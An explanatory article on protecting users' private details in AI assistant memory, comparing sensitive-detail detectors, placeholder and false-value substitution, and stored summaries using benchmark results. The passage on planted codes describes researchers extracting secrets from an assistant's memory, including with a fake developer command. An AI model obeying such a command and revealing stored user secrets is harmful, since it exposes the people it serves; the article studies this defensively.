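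The oldest detectors match patterns, such as a sixteen-digit number, which is probably a bank card number. Pattern matching is fast and predictable, but it can't detect a diagnosis that someone describes in their own words. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a token classifier, a model that uses the surrounding text to predict whether each token belongs to one of its categories. It took 0.34 seconds per message in Chen and colleagues' test.

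MemPrivacy uses a small language model to list the sensitive details in a message. The model's instructions include a sample message in which a man gives his name and mobile number, mentions a diagnosis of mild depression, passes on a verification code and says he likes spicy food. The correct list has four entries, each giving the exact words from the message, the type of detail and its level. The list omits his liking for spicy food because its level is PL1. When a detail has come up before, the user's device reuses the old placeholder.

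The detector also has to decide where a detail begins and ends. If it marked only "1800 yuan" in the fertility clinic example, the device would hide the price and leave the clinic visible. The guidelines call for the shortest phrase that includes both the amount and its purpose.

Two measures describe how well a detector does this. Precision is the share of flagged details that are really sensitive, and recall is the share of sensitive details that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

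F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose Nadia's messages contain ten sensitive details. A detector flags twelve details, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 8/12, or 67%, its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its F1 is 73%. Two sensitive details remain exposed, and the device has hidden four harmless ones. F1 doesn't account for the difference in harm between leaking a password and needlessly hiding a recipe, so recall is the first measure to check when protecting PL4 secrets.

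Chen and colleagues also give partial marks by averaging three scores for each detail that a detector finds, one each for the words, the level and the type. A detector that marks exactly the right words and type but calls a PL3 detail PL2 gets only two-thirds of the marks, although the device would hide the detail completely if the user had chosen to mask both levels. A detector that marks "Alder Street" but leaves out "14" gets about 93% of the marks, even though the house number goes to the cloud. With a recall of 87%, the share of details that leaked could therefore be higher or lower than 13%.

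### How the detectors compare

| Detector | Precision, MemPrivacy-Bench | Recall, MemPrivacy-Bench | F1, MemPrivacy-Bench | F1, PersonaMem-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemPrivacy, 4B | 86.86 | 87.15 | 85.97 | 94.48 |
| MemPrivacy, 0.6B | 86.35 | 85.29 | 84.66 | 93.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.66 | 81.22 | 78.41 | 86.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76.46 | 76.13 | 75.04 | 92.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.40 | 78.13 | 68.99 | 88.06 |
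| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 39.96 | 34.30 | 35.50 | 85.27 |

The MemPrivacy models had an advantage on the first set. Chen and colleagues trained them on conversations by 160 invented users from MemPrivacy-Bench and tested them on conversations by 40 others generated by the same process, while the general models were given only the written guidelines. Qwen3-4B, the base for their 4B version, had an F1 of 59.34 before this training, which raised it substantially. On PersonaMem-v2, which was not part of the training, the lead over the best general model was 2.3 points, down from 7.6 on the first set.

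Neither set's labels are fully independent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted them, and six people then corrected them according to MemPrivacy's own guidelines. Oddly, GPT-5.2 scored only 68.99 against labels it had helped to write. A single pass by a strong general model evidently falls well short of the corrected labels.

The small models are also faster. The 0.6B version took 1.6 seconds per message on MemPrivacy-Bench, compared with about 33 for Gemini and 96 for DeepSeek. These times come from a data-centre GPU, so a phone would be slower. But a small model can run on the user's own device, whereas checking messages with a cloud model exposes them to its provider.

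The Privacy Filter's two scores, 35.50 and 85.27, differ widely. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower one partly to the filter's eight broad categories and partly to its weakness in Chinese, the language of half the benchmark. A third of the marks also depends on MemPrivacy's levels, which OpenAI did not design the filter to assign.

The filter's score may be high largely because few messages contained sensitive details. An F1 calculated from one precision and one recall must lie between them. On PersonaMem-v2, the filter's F1 of 85.27 is lower than both its precision (85.80) and its recall (85.75), so the published figures must be averages over smaller units, most likely messages. About 78% of the messages in that set contain no sensitive details. If an empty list scores 100 on those messages, a detector that never flagged anything would average 78. On that assumption, a filter that flagged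 nothing in the harmless messages and averaged 85.27 overall would have scored only about 32 on the rest. The same calculation gives MemPrivacy's 4B model about 74. Testers should score the messages with sensitive details separately to get a fair picture of exposure.

### What detector errors cost

Lin and colleagues note that masking depends on the detector's recall, and no choice of placeholder can protect a detail the detector missed. Missed details rarely make later answers worse, though, because the model answering the question still sees the original words.

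Wrongly masked details have the opposite effect. They protect nothing, and they cause collateral loss, like Nadia's chicken recipe.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined effect of these errors by keeping typed placeholders and restoration and changing only the detector. Accuracy on MemPrivacy-Bench was as follows:

| Memory system | Unprotected | MemPrivacy's detector | DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | GPT-5.2 |
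|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.37% | 64.07% | 58.05% | 54.03% |
| Mem0 | 68.62% | 67.89% | 37.58% | 32.21% |
| Memobase | 38.62% | 37.89% | 25.50% | 33.56% |

In Mem0, accuracy fell by less than one point with MemPrivacy's own detector, 31 points with DeepSeek and 36 with GPT-5.2, close to the 42 points lost when the system masked every detail irreversibly. The choice of policy mattered far less. With MemPrivacy's detector, accuracy was 68.29% when only PL4 was masked and 67.89% when PL2 to PL4 were masked. On this evidence, choosing a good detector does more to keep answers accurate than relaxing the policy.

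Chen and colleagues conclude that the method depends critically on accurate detection, but they do not establish what went wrong, and their appendix has no analysis of the lost answers. F1 can't fully explain the losses, because the same two detectors lowered LangMem's score by only 7 and 11 points. In Memobase, GPT-5.2 did better than DeepSeek despite its lower F1, although that gap is small enough to be partly luck.

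Wrongly masked details are a plausible cause, especially for GPT-5.2, which had a precision of only 65.40. Inconsistent marking is another. If a detector marks "apixaban" in one message and "apixaban 5 mg" in the next, the device may create [MEDICATION_1] and [MEDICATION_2], and the reader can't tell that they are the same drug. The version of Mem0 in this test keeps old facts when it adds new ones, so such duplicates would accumulate. That might explain why Mem0 was affected most, but nobody has tested it.

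Chen and colleagues may also have tested the swapped detectors on only a subset of the questions, which would weaken the comparison. The other scores on MemPrivacy-Bench match a test of 615 questions with half marks for partly correct answers. Five of the six scores for the swapped detectors cannot come from 615 questions, but all six fit a test of 149. In Mem0, for example, DeepSeek's score would be 56 out of 149 and GPT-5.2's would be 48. On PersonaMem-v2, the scores for the swapped detectors similarly fit 278 questions instead of 563. If the questions in the subset were harder than average, they account for some of the fall. They are unlikely to account for all of it, since LangMem still scored 54% and 58% with the same detectors, presumably on the same questions.

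A tester could look for the cause by correcting one kind of error at a time, starting with the wrongly masked details, and counting how many more questions the assistant then answers correctly.

### Facts that no single message contains

Suppose Nadia asks for alcohol-free cocktails in March, a list of cheeses to avoid in April and advice on fitting a cot into a small bedroom in May. Each message is a harmless PL1 request, but together they suggest that she is pregnant, which is PL3.

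MemPrivacy's detector can't catch this, because it receives one message at a time and returns words from that message. No message contains the word "pregnant", so there is nothing to mark. The detector checks each of the three messages separately and finds that its sensitivity is below the level at which masking starts. It never checks the three together, and their combined sensitivity is above that level.

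Memories that are unremarkable on their own can also identify a person when combined. Garimella gives the example of someone who comes from Berlin, works as a senior data engineer at SAP and has a wife called Maria who is expecting their second child. These three memories together would probably be enough to find the person within two LinkedIn searches. Among the 577 users with at least three memories, 83% had a medium risk of being identified from their memories as a whole, and 2.3% had a high risk.

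Turning messages into memories can add sensitive details that a detector did not find in the messages. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, an average of 47% of the words in a memory entry also appeared in the message that triggered it, compared with 84% in the user's full history. Some of that rise is inevitable because a longer text contains more words, but it suggests that entries draw on earlier conversations. GPT-4o also rated 14% of entries as inferences from what the user had said. One man asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet. An assistant that made a similar inference about Nadia could store "is pregnant" even after the detector had passed all three of her messages. Checking each new entry as well would catch that, but in a cloud-based system the provider would already have made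 the inference.

One precaution is to treat individual details as sensitive if they could reveal more when combined. For this reason, Chen and colleagues put employers, job titles and schools in PL2 even when they appear alone. This would hide SAP and the job title in Garimella's example, but it also removes facts that an assistant needs for much everyday work. Extending it to details such as cheese and cocktails would leave the assistant with little useful information to remember.

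Another option is to examine the store as a whole, as Garimella did by reading each user's memories together. Checking every combination separately is impractical. The profiles in Mireshghallah and colleagues' test averaged 147 attributes, which makes 10,731 pairs and more than half a million groups of three. A language model can read the whole list at once, but it may miss a connection, and whoever runs it sees everything. Lin and colleagues discuss a formal alternative called Pufferfish, which compares what an observer would see if Nadia were pregnant with what they would see if she were not. It can cover clues scattered over many conversations, but it requires an explicit model of how the secret affects what people say, which would be hard to write for ordinary chat.

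Users can also reveal less in their messages. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* proposes a tool called Attribution Shield, which predicts what an assistant might remember from a message and suggests a less personal wording before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, two human annotators judged that the answers remained as useful for 87% or 91% of the reworded versions, depending on how the model had learned the task. The test covered only the immediate answer, but when a message contains nothing personal, the assistant also has no personal details to use in later answers. The tool also rewords each message separately, and a month of impersonal questions about quitting cannabis still reveals a good deal about the user.

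## Choosing what replaces a sensitive detail

Once a detector has marked a sensitive detail, the system has to remove or replace it. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, that choice changed one memory system's accuracy from 27% to 68%, with the same detector and masking policy.

### One sentence, six substitutes

Suppose Nadia writes, "I take apixaban, 5 mg twice a day." Her device marks the drug and the dose, then replaces them before sending the message to the cloud, where a language model decides what to save. The table shows what information each substitute would probably leave for the rest of the system.

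| Substitute | Record in the store | What a search can match | What the reader can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | "Nadia takes something twice a day", or no record | Very little | Neither the dose nor ibuprofen |
| Asterisks | "Nadia takes \*\*\*, \*\*\* twice a day" | The words around the gap | Neither |
| Untyped placeholders | "Nadia takes [MASK_1], [MASK_2] twice a day" | The same placeholder in a question | The dose, if it picks the right placeholder |
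| Typed placeholders | "Nadia takes [MEDICATION_1], [DOSE_1] twice a day" | The same placeholder, or the words "medication" and "dose" | The dose |
| False values | "Nadia takes metformin, 850 mg twice a day" | Ordinary text about a medicine | The dose, but ibuprofen for the wrong drug |
| Generalisation | "Nadia takes a blood thinner twice a day" | "Blood thinner" | Ibuprofen, but not the dose |

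Removing the two details can lose the whole record. "I take twice a day" is hardly worth saving, so the store may end up with no record that Nadia takes anything. Asterisks keep the sentence but make masked records look alike. If Nadia later asks whether she can drink grapefruit juice with apixaban, her device masks the question too, and the search has to match a row of asterisks against a store in which her salary and address are also asterisks.

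Numbered placeholders avoid this problem. The device uses the same placeholder in the question as in the record, so the two share a string that few other records contain. The type label helps when the question doesn't name the drug, because "What dose do I take?" is closer in meaning to [DOSE_1] than to [MASK_2]. The reader can also use the label to choose which placeholder to return.

False values read like ordinary text, so saving and searching work as usual, but an answer can be wrong if the reader relies on one. With metformin, a diabetes drug, in place of Nadia's apixaban, the reader would check ibuprofen against metformin and might write that metformin doesn't usually cause problems with ibuprofen. Nadia's device would then restore the real name, and she would read that apixaban doesn't usually cause problems with ibuprofen. That is false, and acting on it could cause serious bleeding.

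Only generalisation lets the assistant properly answer a question about ibuprofen, but it reveals the kind of drug. The device can give Nadia the dose only if it keeps a separate copy.

### MemPrivacy's main experiment

MemPrivacy replaces sensitive details with typed placeholders and restores them on the user's device, so the cloud receives and stores only masked text. Restoration is simple text replacement and needs no second model.

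Chen and colleagues compared this method with asterisks, which they never changed back to the original details, and with untyped placeholders. All three methods used MemPrivacy's detector, so they differed only in the substitute. The figures are percentages of correct answers. The levels, described in the previous section, run from identifying details (PL2) to passwords and other credentials (PL4).

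| Protection | LangMem, MemPrivacy-Bench | Mem0, MemPrivacy-Bench | Memobase, MemPrivacy-Bench | LangMem, PersonaMem-v2 | Mem0, PersonaMem-v2 | Memobase, PersonaMem-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.37 | 68.62 | 38.62 | 50.98 | 55.42 | 54.35 |
| Asterisks, PL2–PL4 | 38.70 | 26.75 | 21.63 | 38.01 | 44.05 | 46.18 |
| Untyped, PL2–PL4 | 58.70 | 63.90 | 33.90 | 48.31 | 46.71 | 48.49 |
| Typed, PL2–PL4 | 64.07 | 67.89 | 37.89 | 49.38 | 54.71 | 53.11 |
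| Typed, PL3–PL4 | 65.12 | 67.97 | 38.13 | 49.91 | 54.88 | 53.29 |
| Typed, PL4 only | 65.28 | 68.29 | 38.54 | 50.80 | 55.42 | 53.46 |

Typed placeholders kept scores within 1.6 points of the unprotected score in all six comparisons, while asterisks lowered them by 8 to 42 points. Masking fewer levels reduced the loss from typed placeholders further. As the share of privacy-related questions rose, scores fell more clearly with untyped placeholders than with typed ones, and fell most with asterisks.

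The comparison with asterisks favors MemPrivacy, because an assistant that never restores a value can't answer "What dose do I take?", however well its memory works. Untyped placeholders are a fairer baseline. On MemPrivacy-Bench, they close 75% to 90% of the gap between asterisks and typed placeholders, and the type labels add only another four or five points. Most of the advantage over asterisks therefore comes from numbering the placeholders and restoring the values. The experiment didn't test numbered placeholders without restoration, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

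PersonaMem-v2 gives a partial answer because its questions are multiple choice. The reader returns only a letter, so restoration can't improve the answer. Asterisks still lower scores by 8 to 13 points, which is between 28% and 50% of what memory added above guessing. That loss must come from worse records, worse searching or worse understanding by the reader. Type labels also matter more on this set, at least in two of the systems. In Mem0, untyped placeholders beat asterisks by 2.7 points, and adding types gained another 8. In Memobase, the gains were 2.3 and 4.6 points. LangMem showed the reverse, gaining 10.3 points from untyped placeholders and 1.1 from types, and it isn't clear why.

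How seriously should a reader take the small losses under typed placeholders? On MemPrivacy-Bench, LangMem lost only eight answers, and Mem0 and Memobase lost four and a half each, counting half marks. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of the noise. The PersonaMem-v2 conversations contain only 22 PL4 details, and few questions about preferences should depend on a password or an API key. Yet masking only those details lowered Memobase's score by five questions out of 563, when masking all three levels lowered it by seven. Much of that loss could be ordinary variation between runs. On the other hand, masking all three levels lowered the score in every one of the six comparisons, so there is probably some real loss. (The three systems worked from the same masked conversations, so these are not six independent results.)

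### Questions that need the hidden value

A more serious doubt is that MemPrivacy-Bench seems to contain very few questions that depend on which drug a placeholder replaced. Typed placeholders should fail on any such question. For example, the cloud model can't tell whether ibuprofen is safe to take with [MEDICATION_1].

The small losses suggest that few questions ask for a masked value. If typed placeholders turn every correct answer to such a question into a wrong one and change nothing else, LangMem lost eight of these answers, and Mem0 and Memobase lost between four and five each. Dividing by each system's unprotected accuracy gives about 7 to 12 such questions in the whole set, or 1% to 2%. This estimate is rough because lucky gains may have offset some lost answers, and a reader can sometimes guess the value from its surroundings.

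The answering model is also instructed to "use only the information explicitly stated in the memories". Nadia's memories don't state that apixaban is a blood thinner or that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, so a model that follows this instruction shouldn't answer her question even if it has the original record. The benchmark has a category called implicit inference, but those inferences have to come from the stored text. It therefore doesn't test questions that combine a private fact with medical, legal or financial knowledge, although such questions are a large part of why anyone would tell an assistant about a prescription.

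The loss could be much larger for users who often ask questions that depend on a hidden value's meaning, as in the invented 200-question test. If 30% of a user's questions are of this kind, and the assistant would normally get 65% of them right, getting them all wrong would lower its overall accuracy by 19.5 percentage points.

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, give examples of placeholders leading a model to the wrong answer. In one, the model was told that the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40 and asked what followed. With the original text, it correctly answered that the euro had appreciated. When numbered placeholders replaced the two amounts, it reasoned that a euro now cost more dollars but concluded that the euro had lost value. In another example, a tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question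 about eclipses, and the model chose the wrong explanation. The placeholders were consistent and typed in both cases, but they left out information needed to answer the question.

Restoration can also disguise the problem. If the reader answers, "Ibuprofen is usually fine with [MEDICATION_1], but check the leaflet," restoration turns a careless generalisation about an unknown drug into specific advice about apixaban, from a model that was never given the drug's name. An unrestored placeholder would at least have shown Nadia that the name was missing. Chen and colleagues' scoring wouldn't reveal how often this happens, because it checks answers against facts in the conversation, not outside knowledge.

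### When a false value helps

Whether to remove a sensitive detail or replace it with a false one depends on the task. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements. They removed or replaced one statement at a time, had Gemini 2.5 Flash respond, and scored the responses with a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer.

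When the user wanted a task carried out, removing a health detail raised the score slightly, by 0.19. Replacing it with a false one lowered the score by about 13.9, because the model based its answer on the invented condition. False values did a little better than removal in two other situations. When the user wanted a personal, sympathetic reply, a false health detail kept the tone right and scored 1.64 higher. When the user wanted a problem solved, a false financial figure let the model show the calculation and scored 1.33 higher.

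The reward scale has no natural unit, so the important result is that the harm was roughly ten times the benefit. The exact numbers are less reliable, because the 42 combinations of six kinds of request and seven kinds of detail averaged about 46 statements each, and some must have had fewer.

The calculation example also shows why a higher score may not help the user. Suppose Nadia asks for 20% of her salary, and her device sends $58,000 instead of the actual $64,000. The model correctly calculates $11,600. The device then restores the salary, and Nadia reads that 20% of $64,000 is $11,600, when it is $12,800. Restoring the original detail doesn't correct anything the model derived from the substitute. With a placeholder, the model would have had to give a formula or decline, which would have been less impressive but more useful to Nadia than a wrong figure.

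Some studies find much stronger support for false values, but they use measures that favour such values. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) tests a tool that replaces names, addresses, card numbers and similar details with invented ones on the user's device. The changed questions scored 94.85% for similarity of meaning to the originals, against 81.59% with typed placeholders. But "My name is Ashley Wise" resembles "My name is Sarah Mitchell" more than "My name is [PERSON]", whether or not the answer is better. Jathanna leaves a test of answer quality to future work.

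Judging replacements by whether name-recognition software still gives its original output can be very misleading. In *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), a study of medical and other documents, the software agreed with its original output at a rate of 0.611 when false names replaced the real ones and 0.004 when placeholders did, mainly because it never treats [PERSON] as a name. But placeholders did better on a measure of usefulness for whole documents, losing 0.038 compared with 0.072 for false values.

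False values are still a sensible choice for details whose exact content doesn't affect the answer, such as the name at the bottom of a letter. They also suit software that expects a certain format. *SlotGuard* (2026), which deals with the logs of AI agents, found that typed placeholders beat opaque ones. But substitutes in the original format, such as a fake file path for a real one, kept much more of the structure that agents need. Changing false values back to the real ones takes more care than changing back placeholders, because the model may shorten or reuse an invented name. If it writes "Ashley" instead of "Ashley Wise", a search for the full name misses it, but replacing every "Ashley" could corrupt a mention of Ashley County. Jathanna's tool searches for the full value first, then for parts of values that are still missing, then for near matches.

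For questions about nearby shops, the same tool shifts the house number by two to eight. Nadia's 14 Alder Street might become 19 Alder Street. The new address is close enough to find a pharmacy, but it still reveals her street to the provider.

### What the substitutes still reveal

Chen and colleagues define the risk of leakage as the chance that an attacker recovers any private detail from the masked messages, the replies and the memory store. They measure it by how well the detector finds sensitive phrases, treating each phrase it finds as safe, rather than by attacking the system. This is optimistic by their own definition. The test conversations contain an average of 749 private details per user, so if a detector missed each with a probability of 1%, at least one would almost certainly be left unmasked.

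Even a detected phrase can leak information through the label that replaces it. MemPrivacy's standard labels include "Medical Health", "Judicial Record" and "Assets/Income". Nadia's court date might become [JUDICIAL_RECORD_1], which hides the date but reveals that she has some business with a court. The label "Sensitive Identity" reveals less because it covers ethnicity, religion and politics. If no standard label fits, the detector is instructed to make one up based on the phrase's meaning. The instructions don't limit how specific that label can be, so the detector could produce one like [HIV_STATUS_1], which would give away much of what it was meant to protect. A fixed list of broad labels would prevent this but give the reader less information.

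A provider can also learn from the numbers on the placeholders. It can count how many different medical details Nadia has mentioned, see how often each comes up, and connect everything she says about one of them over several months. Suppose she writes in one chat that she bruises easily because of [MEDICATION_1], and in another that she has to stop taking it before the dentist pulls a tooth. Both remarks suggest a blood thinner, and both would help the reader answer her question about ibuprofen. Since the reader runs on the provider's computers, the provider has access to anything the reader can work out about the drug.

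Attack tests have so far been small. Jathanna asked Claude Haiku to recover 196 personal details from 100 masked queries. It recovered three details (one name and two places) when typed placeholders replaced them, and none when false values did. Jathanna argues that placeholders show an attacker where to look. That may be right, but three cases are too few to establish it. If recoveries were equally likely under both methods, all three would come from the same method a quarter of the time.

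Sometimes the identifying information isn't in any phrase that a detector could mark. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested 20 texts that identified people through their roles and relationships, such as an executive whose spouse works for a competitor. A small language model judged whether each text still pointed to the same person or organisation. It judged that 95% of the originals did, along with 95% of the redacted versions and 100% of the versions that another model had rephrased, so redaction made no difference in this test. The sample was small, and the judge was given the correct identity, which makes the task easier than identifying a stranger.

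### Anonymised documents and the questions people ask of them

Companies also anonymise documents before a model searches them and answers questions. An assistant's memory works the same way, by fetching stored text and then answering from it, but anonymising documents has harmed answers much more than masking did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Deußer and colleagues tested five language models from around 2024 on eleven benchmarks, with and without replacing sensitive details with numbered, typed placeholders. They restored the original values before scoring. Most scores fell by a few points with placeholders. Scores fell sharply on RGB, which tests whether a model can combine several retrieved passages and ignore irrelevant ones. Four of the five models scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

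| Model | RGB, original | RGB, masked | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

RGB supplies the relevant passages along with the question, so a failed search can't explain the drop. One likely reason is the amount of masking. The tool replaced names, places, products and other entities throughout, not just one person's secrets, and an average RGB input mentioned 35 different entities. MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, had almost as many mentions but fewer than nine different entities, and its scores barely changed. Across all eleven benchmarks, however, the number of entities didn't reliably predict the loss. Another possible reason is that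 placeholders keep the models from using what they already know about the places and people in the passages. An assistant's memory of one user is closer to MuSR in this respect, because no model has prior knowledge of a user like Nadia.

Deußer and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA scores improved because names trigger false associations that the models learned in training. Their examples show that scores can also rise for worse reasons. In one medical question, the tool hid three of the four answer options, and the model chose the only one it could read. The paper lists that answer as A and the correct answer as C, yet the model's answer received full marks. Small gains on multiple-choice tests are therefore somewhat suspect.

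The study also compared substitutes using GPT-4o mini. On MuSR, using the same generic marker for every detail scored 0.52, and using a type without a number, such as [CITY] for every city, scored 0.58. Numbered, typed placeholders scored 0.70, close to the score for the original text. Random strings, which are distinct but have no type, did about as well as numbered, typed placeholders or slightly worse across the three benchmarks. This fits the pattern on MemPrivacy-Bench that telling hidden details apart matters more than knowing their types. Warning the model that its input was anonymised made no consistent difference.

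The stage at which masking happens also matters. In *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) had GPT-4o mini summarise 800 news articles, emails and court cases, and masked either the source documents or the finished summary. The results for 300 emails from the energy company Enron were typical. Overlap is the similarity in wording to a summary of the original email, from 0 to 1, and leakage is a language model's rating from 0 to 100.

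| Substitute | Overlap, source masked | Overlap, answer masked | Leakage, source masked | Leakage, answer masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.33 | 0.95 | 31 | 38 |
| Type labels | 0.33 | 0.92 | 48 | 43 |
| False values | 0.26 | 0.62 | 30 | 18 |

Masking the answer preserves much more of the wording because the result is the original summary with a few words changed. But the model still reads every email in full, so this protects the details only from whoever receives the answer.

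Unlike in MemPrivacy, type labels did no better than deletion on the source documents. These labels were not numbered, and the original details were not restored. Numbering and restoration seem to account for most of MemPrivacy's advantage. A summary, unlike an answer to a question about one fact, can also leave out a hidden detail and still be good. Labels were rated as leaking more than deletion, which is odd because both methods hid the same details. Under the rating prompt, the judge had to list placeholders among the sensitive items it found, so it may have counted some of them as leaks.

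A different approach is to mask less. TRIP-RAG, which Zhu, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, propose, gives every detail a score:

priority for masking = privacy risk − 0.5 × topical relevance − 0.4 × change in meaning.

Privacy risk is how much a trained model's sensitivity rating for the text drops when the detail is hidden. Topical relevance is how close the detail's embedding is to the whole document's, and change in meaning is how far the document's embedding moves when the detail is removed. The system replaces only details that score above a threshold, using general descriptions such as "a certain age".

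Zhu and colleagues tested TRIP-RAG on over 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and on 70,000 questions about Enron emails. Among other things, they measured how often a search of the masked documents returned the same top result as a search of the originals. With one of the three embedding models, full masking kept 43% of top results in the medical set, and TRIP-RAG kept 72%. For the emails, the figures were 78% and 94%. This is direct evidence that masking can damage search, an effect Chen and colleagues didn't measure separately.

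Better searching didn't always produce much better answers. On the emails, overlap with the correct answer was 0.69 with the original documents, 0.27 with full masking and 0.45 with TRIP-RAG. On the medical conversations, the three scores were 0.13, 0.08 and 0.08. Overlap is a poor measure there because doctors can word a reply in many ways, but the scores give little sign that better searching improved the answers.

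In an extraction attack, TRIP-RAG reduced leakage from 0.23 to 0.17 on the medical set and from 0.63 to 0.33 on the emails. Zhu and colleagues say its protection is comparable to full anonymisation, but their table of attack results omits full masking, so the table doesn't support that comparison.

In TRIP-RAG's medical example, a 32-year-old man asks whether three named products would help him and his wife conceive. Full masking turns the question into whether "a medication / a medication / a medication" is a good option, which nobody could answer. TRIP-RAG hides his age and sex but leaves the product names visible. That is a reasonable trade-off in a collection of strangers' records, because a drug name reveals little when it isn't linked to a person. But the provider knows whose account Nadia's memory store belongs to, so if the system hid her name and kept "apixaban", the provider would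 still know that she takes it.

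## Storing summaries instead of full conversations

Placeholders, false values and broader terms protect only the details that a detector finds. A memory system can also omit details without having to detect them, by saving a short summary of each conversation and discarding the rest. Suppose Nadia writes, "My insurer won't pay for my apixaban. The claim number is 4482-17 and my password for their site is plum-orchard-9. Can you help me appeal?"

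A list of key facts might read, "Nadia takes apixaban. Her insurer won't pay for it." A one-sentence summary might read, "Nadia asked for help with an appeal to her health insurer." The model left the password out of both without being told to, but the list still names the drug.

Storing a summary can protect Nadia from people who break into the store later or question the assistant about her, but only if the system deletes the original conversation. It doesn't protect her from a provider whose model writes the summary.

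### What a summary leaves out

In *The Sleeping Agent*, Kyrkewood (2026) had Claude Haiku condense parts of the ten LoCoMo conversations into paragraphs of three to five sentences. Kyrkewood prompted the model to include facts about the speakers, decisions and plans, and to drop small talk. The summaries kept only 3% of dates and other time expressions word for word. The reader then answered 16% of questions about time correctly, compared with 46% of questions about other single facts.

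In one example, a woman says she went to an LGBTQ support group on 7 May and spoke for ten minutes about coming out to her parents. The summary omits the date and how long she spoke but keeps the support group and the coming-out story, the details she would be most likely to want hidden.

Small changes to the prompt can reverse these losses. When Kyrkewood added one sentence telling the model to keep dates and times, the summaries kept 62% of them, and accuracy on questions about time rose to 47%. A system that relies on summaries for privacy could therefore start storing more personal facts after an update meant only to improve its answers.

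Summaries leave out some details that are harmless and useful. *MemTrace* (2026), an analysis of errors in Mem0, found that the system often kept the topic of a message but dropped the exact word needed to answer a later question. Sometimes it stored nothing when a user stated a lasting preference or constraint.

Two comparisons put figures on the cost:

| Comparison | Question set | Original text | Extracted facts |
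|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts or facts, with the same search | LoCoMo | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| Excerpts or facts, with the same search | LongMemEval | 67.4% | 45.4% |
| Whole conversation or Mem0 facts | LoCoMo | 92.9% | 57.7% |
| Whole conversation or Mem0 facts | LongMemEval | 82.4% | 49.0% |
| Whole conversation or Mem0 facts | PersonaMem-v2 | 69.8% | 62.5% |

The top two rows come from *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026), which changed only the form of the stored text. With extraction, the number of correct answers fell by about a third. The other rows come from *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026), which also changed how much text the reader saw. One reader received the entire conversation and the other received the twenty facts closest to the question, so extraction may not account for all of the gap.

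The gap is smallest on PersonaMem-v2, which asks about users' preferences. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit suggest that stable facts about a person suit this kind of extraction. Many sensitive facts, such as a chronic illness or a salary, are also stable, so a summary probably preserves them too.

### An experiment with planted codes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how summaries affect both the exposure of private information and the answers. They planted three random codes in each of 500 LongMemEval histories. A user's message would mention a code in passing, as in "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". The system then stored the user's messages in full, as key personal facts, or as one sentence per conversation.

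The researchers tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, asking the assistant what it remembered about the user, and sending a fake developer command to print its memory. The extraction rate is the share of codes that the assistant repeated exactly. Each table cell gives the share of questions answered correctly, then the extraction rate, both averaged over tests that retrieved different numbers of records.

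| Reader and question set | Full messages | Key facts | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, LongMemEval | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.50 / 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LongMemEval | 0.59 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LongMemEval (100 histories) | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.24 | 0.48 / 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B, LoCoMo (50 histories) | 0.26 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.21 |

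Storing key facts cut extraction by about 60% in every row, and accuracy usually fell by four or five points. One-sentence summaries gave less consistent protection. They removed nearly all the codes with GPT-4o-mini, but with Gemma they removed only slightly more than key facts did.

When the system stores full messages, retrieving fewer records lowers extraction only at the expense of accuracy. To compare storage methods across settings of one, three and six records, Chen, Zhang and colleagues calculate the area under each method's privacy-utility frontier. If R(k) is the share of correct answers with k records and E(k) is the extraction rate, then

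R\*(a) = the highest R(k) for which E(k) ≤ a

area = ∫₀¹ R\*(a) da.

Here a is the highest extraction rate that someone is willing to accept. For each value of a from 0 to 1, the formula takes the best accuracy available within that limit, and the area is the average of those accuracies. With full messages and Gemma, even one record gives an extraction rate of 0.47, so limits below that contribute nothing. Adding the contributions of one, three and six records gives

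0.46 × (0.83 − 0.47) + 0.60 × (0.90 − 0.83) + 0.66 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.27.

Key facts score 0.39 and one-sentence summaries 0.38. With GPT-4o-mini, the three areas are 0.32, 0.43 and 0.54.

The area is convenient for ranking designs but a poor guide to whether any of them is acceptable. It gives a 95% limit on leaks the same weight as a 5% limit, although nobody would accept having 95% of their passwords leaked. An assistant with no memory would also score well, because it can't leak anything. If it could answer 40% of the questions unaided, its area would be 0.40, slightly higher than the area for key facts with Gemma.

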